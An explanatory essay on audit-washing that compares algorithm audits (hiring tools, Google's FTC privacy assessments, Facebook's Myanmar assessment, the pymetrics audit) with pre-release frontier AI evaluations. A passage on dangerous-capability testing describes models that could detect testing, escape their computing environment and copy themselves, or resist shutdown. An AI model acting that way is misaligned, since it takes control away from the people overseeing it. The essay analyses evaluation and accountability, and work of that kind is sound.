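# Audit-washing: what scholars of algorithmic accountability expected to go wrong with frontier AI evaluations

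## How algorithm audits and frontier model evaluations work

An algorithm audit assesses an automated system against stated expectations in order to hold someone accountable for the result. Journalists, academics and consultants have audited hiring software, facial recognition and the scores that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A frontier model evaluation is a structured test of the abilities or behavior of a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In 2023 AI companies, researchers and governments made these tests, usually run before a model's release, central to their plans for governing advanced AI. Scholars and civil-society groups who had watched the earlier audits were uneasy. They already used the term "audit-washing" for using an inadequate audit to give false assurance that a system or company meets norms or laws.

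### Algorithm audits

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe an audit as a comparison between how a product behaves and what someone has clearly said it should do. That expectation can come from a statute, a contract, a technical standard or the vendor's own advertising. Open-ended questions about how a system affects the people around it often fall outside the comparison. The auditor then reports to someone, such as the company, the public, a regulator or a court.

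Audits are usually classified by the auditor's contractual relationship with the company. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, call an audit first-party when the company's own staff do it. Amazon, for example, dropped a planned hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The story made headlines in 2018, partly because companies so rarely release such findings. In a second-party audit, the company hires a contractor, as the candidate-screening firm pymetrics did when it brought in computer scientists from Northeastern University. A third-party auditor has no contract with the company. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, independently tested Northpointe's reoffending scores in 2016 and found that they wrongly marked Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than white defendants.

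Auditors with more access to a system tend to publish less about it. In an interview for Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, Costanza-Chock said that in-house auditors ought to be able to do excellent work but do not tell the public what they find. Hired auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements. Third-party auditors publish their findings but have the least access to the systems they investigate.

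The vocabulary is less settled than this suggests. *Outsider Oversight* uses "third party" for an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit. Facebook's hiring of the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to study its effects on human rights in Myanmar is a third-party audit by that definition, but a second-party audit if what matters is whether the auditor has a contract with the company. The paper adds that investigations by journalists and academics are not conventionally considered audits. Raji co-wrote both papers in the same year, so the difference in usage is not a dispute between rival camps. But it means that a company can advertise a "third-party audit" in an ordinary sense of the phrase while a reader imagines an investigation like ProPublica's.

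The field was also small. Costanza-Chock and co-authors listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work touched on algorithm audits. Of the 152 who answered their survey, 56 had taken part in an audit.

Hiring audits show the arithmetic most plainly, because American regulators long ago supplied a number. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the legal term for a practice that falls harder on one group. Suppose a screening tool passes 75% of the men who apply and 70% of the women. Divide the lower rate by the higher:

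0.70 ÷ 0.75 = 0.93

The ratio is above 0.80, so the tool meets the test. With men at 75%, the women's rate would have to drop below 60% for the tool to fail.

According to Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, pymetrics told customers that it checked each candidate model against the four-fifths rule before deployment and retrained the models that needed it. This claim was specific enough for the Northeastern team to test, which they did by examining the firm's code and feeding it deliberately biased data.

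Passing the four-fifths test is weaker evidence than it looks. The OFCCP, the Labor Department office that polices federal contractors, treats a ratio under 0.80 as an initial sign that it should look further. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, warned in 2023 that it might not accept compliance with the rule as proof that a hiring tool was lawful, Mondaq reported. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, a law-review article, argues that the test is crude, that it catches practices that deserve no scrutiny and misses some that do, and that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees, so a tool that chose applicants by coin toss would pass.

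Even this number may be dropped. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (October 2026) reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines it comes from. The commission's published agenda had projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though National Law Review notes that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

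### Evaluations of frontier models

A single ratio can describe part of a hiring tool's behaviour because the tool does one job on a known group of people. A frontier model has many uses, including drafting letters, writing software and answering chemistry questions, and its developer may discover an ability only after training. Evaluators therefore start with a possible harm and ask whether the model could help someone cause it, for example by breaking into a network or building a weapon.

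*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) set out the programme for frontier model evaluation. Thirteen of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, companies whose models they proposed to test. The paper defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to the social and political order. It proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could cause such harm, and alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to.

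Their list of dangerous capabilities has nine entries. Some are skills that a criminal or hostile state would want, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, manipulating people or helping to make a bioweapon. Others would help a model escape human control. Situational awareness, for instance, is a model's ability to tell whether its developers are training it, testing it or deploying it. Self-proliferation is its ability to break out of its computing environment, raise money and keep copies of itself running elsewhere.

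An evaluator picks one of these, designs a task that requires that skill and then tries hard to get the model to succeed. Google DeepMind's researchers were working on a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a word chosen in advance. ARC Evals, then the evaluations team of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

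A model can have abilities that nobody has found yet, so evaluators must try hard to bring them out. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that getting it to write out its reasoning made it markedly better at some tasks. Evaluators therefore experiment with prompts and sometimes give the model extra training.

Alignment is harder to test. A model's statement that it doesn't object to being switched off is very little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluators to test models in as wide a range of situations as possible, set traps that would expose a badly behaved model, and eventually study models' internal workings as well as their answers.

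They also wanted the results to change decisions. Before a large training run, developers would test smaller models for early warnings, and they would keep testing at intervals during the run. Bad results should delay or pause training. Developers would test again before release, with the option of not releasing the model, and continue testing afterwards, since users find new tricks and developers connect models to new tools. The rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves.

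The auditors of pymetrics's hiring tool had a threshold of 0.80, but in 2023 there was no agreed score on a hacking test above which a model was too dangerous to sell. The evidence also differs. ProPublica counted errors in scores that courts had already given to real defendants, whereas a pre-release evaluation is closer to a forecast of harm that has not yet happened. A clean result from such an evaluation may mean only that the evaluators did not find the right prompt.

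The two fields also looked for different failures. Shevlane and colleagues excluded the harm that models cause by performing important tasks badly, because they thought existing kinds of testing suited it better. Algorithm auditors focused on this kind of failure, such as face-recognition systems misidentifying people.

Algorithm audits and frontier model evaluations overlap when someone outside the company uses test results to judge whether a model should go on sale. Shevlane and colleagues called this an external model audit, and cited Raji's work on auditing when they proposed it. But outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access, so they cannot do what ProPublica did to Northpointe. For that reason, most outside testing of frontier models before release is commissioned evaluation, meaning that the developer arranges the test, whether or not it pays for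 it.

### How evaluations became central in 2023

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to make AI systems accountable. Its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) covered automated systems of every kind, not only frontier models. It cited existing rules such as New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and which the city had not yet begun to enforce. NTIA also asked how "supposed accountability measures might mask or minimize AI risks", which is the concern behind the term audit-washing.

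NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals writing for themselves. Of the roughly 175 from organisations or people writing on their behalf, 48% came from industry, 37% from advocacy groups and 15% from research bodies, according to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024).

One reply came from four researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, writing in a personal capacity. Their *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (Thornton, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) covers only foundation models, the large pre-trained models on which other companies build products. They pointed out that a flaw in one of these models can spread quickly through everything built on it.

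The GovAI researchers argued for outside audits because governments could not regulate models whose abilities they did not know, and even the developers knew only a little. Audits would supply that information, and in time their findings might justify stopping a training run or a release. The researchers considered companies' own tests necessary but not enough, because a company's interests are not always the public's and no single company has the staff or range of expertise to check everything such a model might do. In a survey they cited, 98% of the experts who responded supported third-party audits of models.

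They acknowledged three weaknesses in how audits were done. First, very few people or organisations could audit a cutting-edge model. Second, those who could often lacked the access they needed. Many had to wait for the public release and then use the same interface as paying customers, although some tests require much closer access. Third, there were no established criteria and no reliable way to test whether a model had a particular desirable or undesirable property.

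Their remedies addressed problems familiar from hiring audits. Citing *Outsider Oversight*, they argued that companies should not have exclusive control over who audits them, what the audit covers, what the auditor sees or whether the findings are made public. To stop audits from turning into "box-ticking exercises", they suggested having several auditors examine the same company and comparing their findings, and noted that France already requires two firms to audit the accounts of listed companies jointly. They said government should start immediately on standards and secure access for researchers, and soon afterwards require third-party audits before and after release. They also said it should have the power to block the deployment of a sufficiently harmful model.

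In May, Shevlane and colleagues had called the supply of outside auditors under-developed and warned that too much faith in test results could lead companies to release risky models "under a false sense of security". They still thought evaluation necessary, though not sufficient, and urged policymakers to require external audits for the most capable systems.

The first commitments governments obtained were voluntary, and the White House announced them on 21 July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to carry out internal and external security testing of their AI systems before release, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The testing was to include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce unwanted results so that its makers can find the flaws.

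The White House commitments were not binding. According to a summary on JD Supra, they applied to generative models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, so when announced they covered no model already in public use. Eight more companies signed in September. The July text left out the independent choice of auditor and the power to block a release, both of which were in the GovAI recommendations in June.

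### The critics

Most of the people who objected had studied automated decisions about jobs, benefits and policing. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society are research institutes in New York that study the social effects of technology. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after Google forced her out in a dispute over a paper on large language models. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a privacy group in Washington, and Accountable Tech campaigns against the power of the large platforms. Deborah Raji has audited facial recognition systems and written about how to design such audits. The law professor Ellen Goodman wrote *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) with Julia Tréhu. The sociologist Mona Sloane has studied hiring algorithms and the audits of them.

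In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and her co-authors wanted better audits, done by independent auditors who have real access and publish what they find. The AI Now Institute, in a 2023 chapter on algorithmic accountability, doubted that audits deserved such a central place and preferred bright-line rules, which forbid or require something with little room for judgement. Both were writing about algorithm audits in general and did not assess tests of frontier models, but AI Now's disagreement with GovAI is relevant to those tests. The GovAI researchers saw missing criteria as a sign of a young field, a problem that money and standard-setting could fix. AI Now thought that people might never agree on standards of harm for large, sprawling systems, and that in the meantime audits would more likely than not become a checkbox exercise.

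## What audit-washing means and how the argument from past audits runs

Audit-washing is a more serious charge than wasting time on a checkbox exercise, because it implies that an audit can do harm. People hear that someone has checked a system, and they stop worrying about it. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu set out the charge in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They blamed the false assurance on inadequate audits and on audits without clear standards, which let a company claim credit "without doing the work". Such an audit is meaningless at best, and at worst it distracts people from the harm it should have reduced or helps to excuse that harm.

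Goodman and Tréhu welcomed the new audit laws and wanted legislators to specify who would do each audit, which parts of the system it would cover, what it was for and what standard the auditor would apply. In the working-paper version, *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022), they more bluntly called it "fanciful at this stage" to expect algorithm audits to work like established financial audits. Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices* identifies Goodman as a senior adviser at NTIA.

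The papers on audit-washing dealt with social media platforms and automated decisions about people. Anyone who applies the term to frontier models is inferring from those cases.

### Where the idea comes from

Goodman and Tréhu liken audit-washing to greenwashing and ethics-washing, in which a company gains a reputation for sustainability or ethics through cosmetic or trivial steps. A company can greenwash using only its own claims and packaging. Audit-washing also relies on the credibility of an auditor, which should make it more persuasive.

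The suspicion is older than algorithm audits. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s. Auditing had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, and Power traced its growth to political demands for accountability. He thought people expected more of audits than audits could deliver. Auditors often examined an organisation's system of internal controls instead of the work being controlled, so an organisation could pass by keeping its records in order. The book's subtitle, "Rituals of Verification", compares audits to rituals, which can comfort people even when everyone taking part is sincere.

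Power argued in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) that accounting and auditing do not inherently destroy value and may add to it.

### What audit-washing is not

A company can audit-wash even with a sound report. Suppose a competent auditor tests one version of a hiring tool for one kind of bias and states those limits on the first page. If the company then advertises the tool as "independently audited for fairness", it is audit-washing, because it implies a broader audit than the one performed. A bad audit is not audit-washing if nobody uses it to reassure anyone, as when an auditor tests the tool on the wrong data and the company notices and throws the report away.

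"Safety-washing" is a looser term for when an AI company passes off ordinary product work, or research that mainly makes models more capable, as a contribution to safety. A company can safety-wash with just a mission statement and no test. It can also audit-wash without making a broad claim about safety, for instance by citing a weak test as proof that it kept a specific promise.

For contrast, Goodman and Tréhu describe an audit that the Dutch government published in March 2022. The auditors applied a public framework to nine algorithms that government agencies were using, and six failed. Goodman and Tréhu doubt that private companies would give auditors as much access. Still, the Dutch audit had a real chance of producing an unwelcome result, which a washed audit lacks.

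Goodman and Tréhu's wording leaves it unclear whether audit-washing requires bad intent. The phrase "claim credit without doing the work" suggests a company that is acting knowingly, while their main definition concerns only the effect, false assurance. Requiring intent would make the charge almost impossible to prove from outside, and it would excuse a company that sincerely believed in its own weak tests. But if the effect alone were enough, an honest auditor would be guilty of audit-washing whenever a journalist misread the report.

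The most workable reading lies between these. Audit-washing is presenting an audit as showing more than it did, in a way that would give an ordinary listener false confidence. Whether anyone believed the claim determines how much harm it did, but not whether it counts as audit-washing, just as an advertisement can be misleading even if nobody buys the product.

### Google's privacy assessments

In 2011 Google settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. The FTC's order required Google to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside assessor report on it. Facebook accepted similar terms. David Vladeck, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that auditors would make sure the companies kept the commitments in their privacy policies. A colleague in the enforcement division predicted that an audit might take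 six months.

*Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) examined the heavily redacted public reports and found them woefully inadequate. The Google assessors checked seven points, which Gray considered so vague or repetitive as to be meaningless. Two of them were that Google had a written privacy programme and that it had employees working on it. The assessors looked for some evidence of each point, such as privacy training for some staff or a form for managers to complete when a privacy issue came up.

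Google had chosen a type of audit called an attestation, in which the assessor relies on statements by the company's own management. This can be circular, because the assessor certifies that the privacy programme is reasonable on the strength of management's assertion that it is. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar, documents its height and gets a certificate for clearing it. To illustrate a tougher check, another expert said that an assessor asks whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set up an account with a weak one.

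Goodman and Tréhu rely on the Berkeley law scholar Chris Hoofnagle, who showed that doing well in these assessments had little to do with protecting privacy. One assessment of Google suggested perfect compliance during a period when courts ruled against the company several times, including in cases that suggested it had violated federal wiretapping law.

The Google case fits the definition because the assessments could not support what officials had said about them. But much of the false assurance came from the regulator, before the assessors had reported anything. Gray cites a 2017 comment to the FTC by the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, which proposed that any staff member who called an assessment an audit should stay after work and write out 100 times that it was not one. All of this could have happened without Google meaning to deceive anybody, since, according to Gray, the order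 itself required less than people thought.

### Facebook's assessment in Myanmar

Goodman and Tréhu's other example is weaker, and they get an important fact wrong. The example is the second-party study on Myanmar for which Facebook hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). According to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), Facebook paid for the work and BSR kept editorial control. Goodman and Tréhu write instead that Meta, as Facebook's owner is now called, assessed its own role in the genocide there, and they present this as a firm auditing itself without clear standards.

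BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people there who were affected by Facebook or had a stake in its conduct, and interviewed Facebook employees. They wrote that their assessment was "not an audit", that they had applied no professional auditing standard, and that their conclusions were only as reliable as the information they had received, some of it from Facebook. They had not tried to establish how well Facebook carried out its own policies.

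Latonero and Agarwal (2021), in *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI*, found two serious gaps in BSR's assessment of Facebook in Myanmar. BSR did not discuss how Facebook's News Feed algorithm affected human rights, although the algorithm favoured posts likely to hold people's attention and could therefore amplify sensational falsehoods. It also did not address the decades of persecution of the Rohingya, the Muslim minority who were the victims of the genocide. Latonero and Agarwal thought any assessment in Myanmar should have started with the Rohingya. They reported that BSR had concluded that Facebook did not cause or contribute to human rights harms in the country, and they warned that an assessment with such gaps could become a "shield" for a company that wanted to show it took human rights seriously.

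It is hard to say who was misled, or about what. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) observed that news outlets had reported BSR's assessment as a mea culpa by Facebook, perhaps partly because of the note a Facebook manager released with it, but that the findings gave a different picture. Lawfare also described the document as stressing the positive side of Facebook's role and somewhat playing down its responsibility. So some readers may have come away with the false impression that Facebook had admitted more than BSR had found, which is different from false assurance that a company has behaved well.

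If this was audit-washing, it consisted of letting people believe that someone had thoroughly examined Facebook's part in the violence. BSR's own disclaimers are evidence against that reading. It looks more like BSR did a limited assessment with a very serious omission, and Facebook was then free to use the assessment as it liked.

### The argument about frontier models

The worry about frontier evaluations carries the lesson of such cases over to a new kind of test. Different critics have voiced different parts of it. Put together, the argument has four premises:

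1. A published evaluation makes people trust the developer more, or press less hard for rules.
2. The developer controls enough of the test to shape its result.
3. Nothing compels the developer to act on a bad result.
4. Frontier evaluations resemble earlier audits in these respects.

Therefore frontier evaluations may give companies legitimacy without constraining them.

Critics needed the fourth premise because frontier evaluation was too new in 2023 to have much of a record. They could not show the first three premises directly for frontier models, so they argued from past audits of Google and Facebook. The comparison matters less as people learn more about frontier evaluations.

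### Trust and pressure for rules

The Google case contains hints that the first premise is true. Gray warned that the FTC's boasts about policing privacy could backfire, because people might share more personal information online if they thought the agency was guarding it. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody in Gray's account measured whether it happened. On pressure for rules, Gray quotes Berin Szoka of the think tank TechFreedom, who remarked that the FTC was finding a way to regulate online privacy without national legislation, so at least one observer saw the settlements as a partial substitute for a law.

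The obvious objection is that publishing an evaluation can hurt the company being evaluated. Facebook's 2020 civil rights audit led to scathing headlines about the company. A test showing that a model can help someone build a weapon is also an argument for regulating the model.

A critic might reply that even bad results reassure people, since a company that publishes its own failings looks candid. That may be true, but if both good and bad results reassure people, nothing could count against the premise. A better version makes a prediction that could fail. Researchers could show some people a real evaluation report and others only a description of the model, then ask both groups how much they trust the developer and how strictly they want government to regulate it. They would need to test both reassuring and alarming reports, preferably with legislative staff as well as the public. Records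 of what lawmakers said when they weakened or dropped a bill would help test the second half of the premise, which opinion surveys can't settle.

### Control over the test

Google chose the attestation model from several that standard-setting bodies offered, and its management supplied the statements the assessors relied on. The contracts between Google and the assessors are not public. A frontier AI developer has power from an earlier stage, because it decides whether outsiders can evaluate its model.

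But a company that controls the arrangements for an audit doesn't necessarily control the result. BSR had the final say on its text, and the auditors Facebook hired to examine its civil rights record criticised the company severely. A developer also has selfish reasons to want accurate tests, since releasing a model that helped someone kill thousands of people would be very bad for business.

Critics can answer that clients usually influence an assessment through the choice of questions. If the assessor never asks about the News Feed, there is no embarrassing finding to suppress. This is a good general point, but the Myanmar case does not prove it. Latonero and Agarwal attribute the omissions to a lack of the right mix of expertise and to methods that did not suit AI systems. They do not show that Facebook steered BSR away from anything, and an assessor can leave out the central issue without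 the client's influence.

The best evidence would come from pairs of tests on the same model, one commissioned before release and one done independently afterwards. If the independent testers kept finding dangerous abilities that the commissioned testers had missed, that would support the premise. Some gap is likely even if all the testers are honest, because later testers have more time and know more techniques. The comparison would therefore have to give both groups similar time, tools and methods.

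Reading the contracts would also help. Gray points to a 2014 FTC case against the lender Consumer Portfolio Services, where the terms gave agency staff access to the outside monitor's employees and working papers. A similar clause in contracts for frontier evaluations would let a regulator see whether the developer had narrowed the questions.

### Consequences of a bad result

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, breaks accountability into three powers: demanding information, discussing it with the party responsible and imposing a sanction. The model is Magna Carta, which in 1215 let a council of 25 barons take complaints to the king of England and use force if he did not put matters right. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction. The argument is about AI in general, not frontier evaluations specifically.

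By this measure, Google's and Facebook's assessments failed in opposite ways. The FTC could punish Google, and fined it $22.5 million for bypassing the privacy settings on Apple's Safari browser, in breach of the 2011 settlement. Technology Policy Institute's *Lessons from the Federal Trade Commission’s $22.5 million Google fine* called this the largest fine the agency had ever imposed. But the assessments gave the FTC little information about when to use that power. As Gray explains, the agency's privacy cases usually arise from problems that a company has overlooked or failed to disclose properly, and an assessor who relies on management's statements will rarely find those.

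Facebook had plenty of information about Myanmar. Local civil-society leaders travelled to its headquarters in California several times between 2015 and 2017 to warn that people were using the platform to stir up violence. According to Latonero and Agarwal, the company all but ignored them. The leaders could inform Facebook and discuss the problem with it, but they could not make it act.

So the Google case is a poor illustration of the third premise as stated. A critic could instead make the weaker claim that the penalties are too small to matter. Hoofnagle took this view of privacy law. In the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, he pointed to France's €150,000 fine against Google in 2014 and estimated that fines on dominant platforms would have to reach nine figures to change their behaviour; the Safari fine was an eight-figure sum.

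Some frontier developers went further than the non-binding White House commitments. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. This is a real answer to the premise, because it ties a test result to a decision in advance. But a company that makes such a promise can rewrite it, and usually decides for itself whether a model has met the conditions for a pause.

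A public promise is still awkward to break, because employees and journalists can hold the company to it, and regulators might be able to as well. Gray notes that the FTC has pursued companies that violated an express privacy statement, and it could conceivably treat a broken safety promise the same way. Goodman and Tréhu doubted that embarrassment alone would be enough, judging that damage to Facebook's reputation had not forced the reforms it needed.

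To test the premise, researchers would need to collect the bad results and see what each developer did next. A delayed release would count against it, particularly if the delay cost the company money and ordinary engineering problems couldn't explain it. The premise could also stop being true in one country but remain true in others, if a legislature passed a law requiring developers to respond to dangerous findings.

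### How far frontier evaluations resemble earlier audits

The table compares the usual bias audit with frontier evaluation as it stood in 2023. The differences that matter here affect how much a result can be trusted, who controls the test, or what follows from failing it.

| | Bias audit of a hiring tool | Frontier evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester looks for | Unequal results for different groups | Dangerous abilities or behaviour |
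| Yardstick | Discrimination law and the four-fifths rule | Thresholds set by the developer, if any |
| Evidence | Decisions about real or simulated applicants | Tasks that stand in for a harm that has not happened |
| Who can challenge a clean result | Rejected applicants, regulators, researchers | Mainly other researchers, and mostly after release |
| Cost of a wrong clean result | Lost jobs, spread over many people | In the worst case, mass deaths |

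Defenders of frontier evaluations can argue that the testers are looking for problems. Google's assessors looked for evidence that a privacy programme existed, whereas a frontier evaluator tries to get a model to do something dangerous and counts it as a discovery when it does. That is much closer to trying the weak password than to reading the password policy. It weakens the second premise, because people looking for danger are harder to steer towards a comfortable answer.

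Frontier evaluations differ less from earlier audits than they seem to, because some earlier auditors, such as ProPublica and the Northeastern team, were adversarial too. An evaluator who finds nothing has to decide when to stop looking, and a developer with a launch date may want that to be soon. An evaluation most resembles a box-ticking assessment when the evaluators report that they found nothing, which is also the result a company would most like to advertise.

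Defenders can also say that the risks differ in kind. A biased hiring tool mostly harms applicants, and its vendor may never feel the effects. A catastrophe caused by an AI model could destroy the company that built it and endanger its own staff, so the developer has a stronger motive than a hiring vendor to take bad results seriously. But false assurance also does more harm when the risks are more severe, and errors are harder to expose. If evaluators wrongly conclude that a model cannot help with a biological attack, there may be nothing to check their forecast against until someone attempts one.

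A developer that publishes a threshold and promises to stop when a model reaches it has done something Google did not do in the public versions of its assessments. The high-jump complaint applies only in part to such a developer, because it still sets its own bar but outsiders can see how high the bar is. The expert whom Gray quotes asked for this kind of disclosure as a basis for deciding how far to trust a company with sensitive data.

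The absence of law is a larger problem for the defenders. Goodman and Tréhu discuss a proposed Washington, DC law under which businesses would audit their own algorithms for discrimination and report to the attorney general. They thought self-audits might be sufficient there, because civil rights law already defines discrimination, but would have different effects where the harms are less well understood or regulated. They did not have frontier models in mind, but the description fits them well. If so, a frontier evaluation needs more independence than a hiring audit to earn the same trust, and in 2023 it often had less. At least a developer cannot use a weak evaluation to claim that it has met a legal standard where none exists, so the false assurance can only be about safety or the company's own promises.

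Frontier models also have fewer identifiable victims. Someone who loses a job because of a biased tool can complain to a regulator or sue, and each complaint is a chance to discover that the audit was bad. People who would be harmed by a future catastrophe can't complain about an evaluation today, so false assurance probably lasts longer. Myanmar is a reason for caution about this argument, because the Rohingya were easy to identify and local groups had warned for years about hatred against them, yet BSR still left out the history of their persecution.

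On balance, the comparison holds best for control over access and the lack of outside standards, and worst for the testers' attitude. Researchers could test it by scoring a sample of old audits and a sample of frontier evaluations on who picked the tester, who wrote the criteria, whether the tester could publish freely and what happened after a bad result. The old failures would be a fair guide to the new ones if most frontier evaluations resembled Google's privacy assessments, but if most resembled the Dutch government's audit, critics would have to base their case on evidence from frontier models alone.

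## Auditors who are paid by the company and answer the question it sets

A company that commissions an audit usually chooses the auditor. It can read the candidates' published work and has no reason to pick the one most likely to embarrass it. The company and the auditor then agree on a fee and a scope, which sets what the auditor will examine, what kind of failure it will look for and how it will measure it. The auditor works knowing that the client may want another audit next year, or some consulting in between. An auditor who hopes for more work can please the client without lying, by settling doubtful cases in the client's favour or accepting a question that is likely to have a reassuring answer.

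If a public fund paid the auditor, the fee would no longer influence the findings, but the company could still avoid awkward questions if it decided what the auditor was asked.

### Evidence from other industries

Companies that choose their own auditor may choose a lenient one, as car owners have done with vehicle inspectors. Raji and colleagues cite studies of this in their review of research on audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. Owners were less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had given their car a bad report. Stations with more chances to sell other services were also more likely to pass cars that did not meet the standard.

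The best evidence on payment is a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits. Auditors reported more accurately when the government paid them from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. Because the trial was randomised, the difference is unlikely to be due to dirtier firms hiring worse auditors.

Repeat business also seems to weaken audits. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, monitors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Financial auditors tended to do poorer work when a client was willing to buy other services from them later. The best-known example is Enron, an American energy company that paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting while its accounts overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

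Some research is more encouraging. One study found that the chance to sell other services did not affect the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, a critique of hiring algorithms, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) note that outside auditors need a reputation for good work even when the company pays them. But the value of that reputation depends on who the customers are. For example, many car owners preferred emissions testing stations with a reputation for leniency.

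After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Raji and colleagues proposed something similar for AI. A regulator or accrediting body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay, and an oversight board would discipline auditors who broke the rules. The board would also decide whether auditors had to rotate between clients and whether they could sell those clients anything else. The evidence for rotation is mixed, since a new auditor brings a fresh perspective but may need a long time to understand a complicated company.

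Costanza-Chock and co-authors reached similar conclusions from their survey of practitioners. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, and formal evaluation of the auditors. Raji and colleagues warned that without such changes, a "third-party" audit may work no differently from a company auditing itself when the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little about the result.

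These studies are about cars, factories and accounts. Someone can retest a car's exhaust to check whether the first inspector was right, but checking an audit of an algorithm is often harder. They also focus more on fees and familiarity than on who writes the question. An audit of the hiring firm pymetrics is useful here because its auditors published the contract.

### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics, founded in 2013, screens job applicants with a set of online games. The games record how people play, including traits such as their appetite for risk. For each job, some of the employer's successful staff play the same games, and pymetrics builds a model that picks out applicants who play as they do. pymetrics runs its bias check before release on a test group of earlier players who have stated their sex and ethnicity.

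In March 2020 pymetrics signed a research agreement with Northeastern University for an audit led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson. The price was $104,465, payable in three roughly equal instalments: on signing, at the end of April, and within 30 days of the project's end in July. The summary of the auditors' final report describes the payments as "up-front". Wilson and colleagues explain later in the report that the instalments all arrived before they gave pymetrics their findings.

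Before the work began, the contract defined fairness as meeting the four-fifths rule for race and gender. The auditors would check that pymetrics deployed no model that failed this rule.

Wilson also had to promise not to take a job with any competitor of pymetrics before he could see its code and data, according to *Algorithm Audits*, the web page where his team published the paperwork. This was an odd promise for an auditor, because it ruled out working for the client's rivals but not for the client, though a startup has good reason to protect its secrets this way. The contract also gave pymetrics the right, even before there were any results, to use the university's name and logo in a press release announcing the project.

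The auditors took the conflict of interest seriously and asked other academics whether they should accept money at all. They decided that a norm of unpaid audits would exclude people who could not afford to work for nothing and would exploit graduate students. The fee went to the university as a grant and did not depend on the outcome. pymetrics had 30 days to read the report before publication and could remove proprietary information, but it could not edit or suppress the findings. If the findings were bad, it could start fixing the problems and have the report describe the fixes.

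Wilson's team also kept its test methods from the company, though not completely, because the work plan attached to the contract already described feeding the system training data made up entirely of white men.

### What the auditors tested and what they left out

pymetrics gave the auditors eight of the working files in which its data scientists build models. One was a blank template, and the other seven came from recent work for clients. The auditors spent most of their time on a single file that came with all its data. They found that the code calculated the four-fifths ratio correctly for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups, and did not use sex or race to train the models.

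The auditors then tried to cheat the system as a dishonest employer might, with doctored data sets that over-represented groups such as white men. Each time, the software either failed to produce a model that met the rule or corrected the bias.

The steps that depended on people were less secure. The software allowed a data scientist to upload a model without running the bias test. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

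The auditors also looked at missing data. Black players had more gaps in their results than other groups, and pymetrics filled gaps with the median value for all players. Of the seven methods the auditors compared, filling with the median reproduced the real data least accurately. But when they rechecked pymetrics's chosen model with better methods, it still met the four-fifths rule at the cut-offs the company used. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they listed.

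The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or the groups it covered, and not to test combinations of those groups, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predicted job performance, which they said was beyond their competence as computer scientists. They made no claims about models that pymetrics had customised for particular clients. They also did not audit the company's yearly checks on how its models treated real applicants, although the work plan had called for staff to walk them through those checks.

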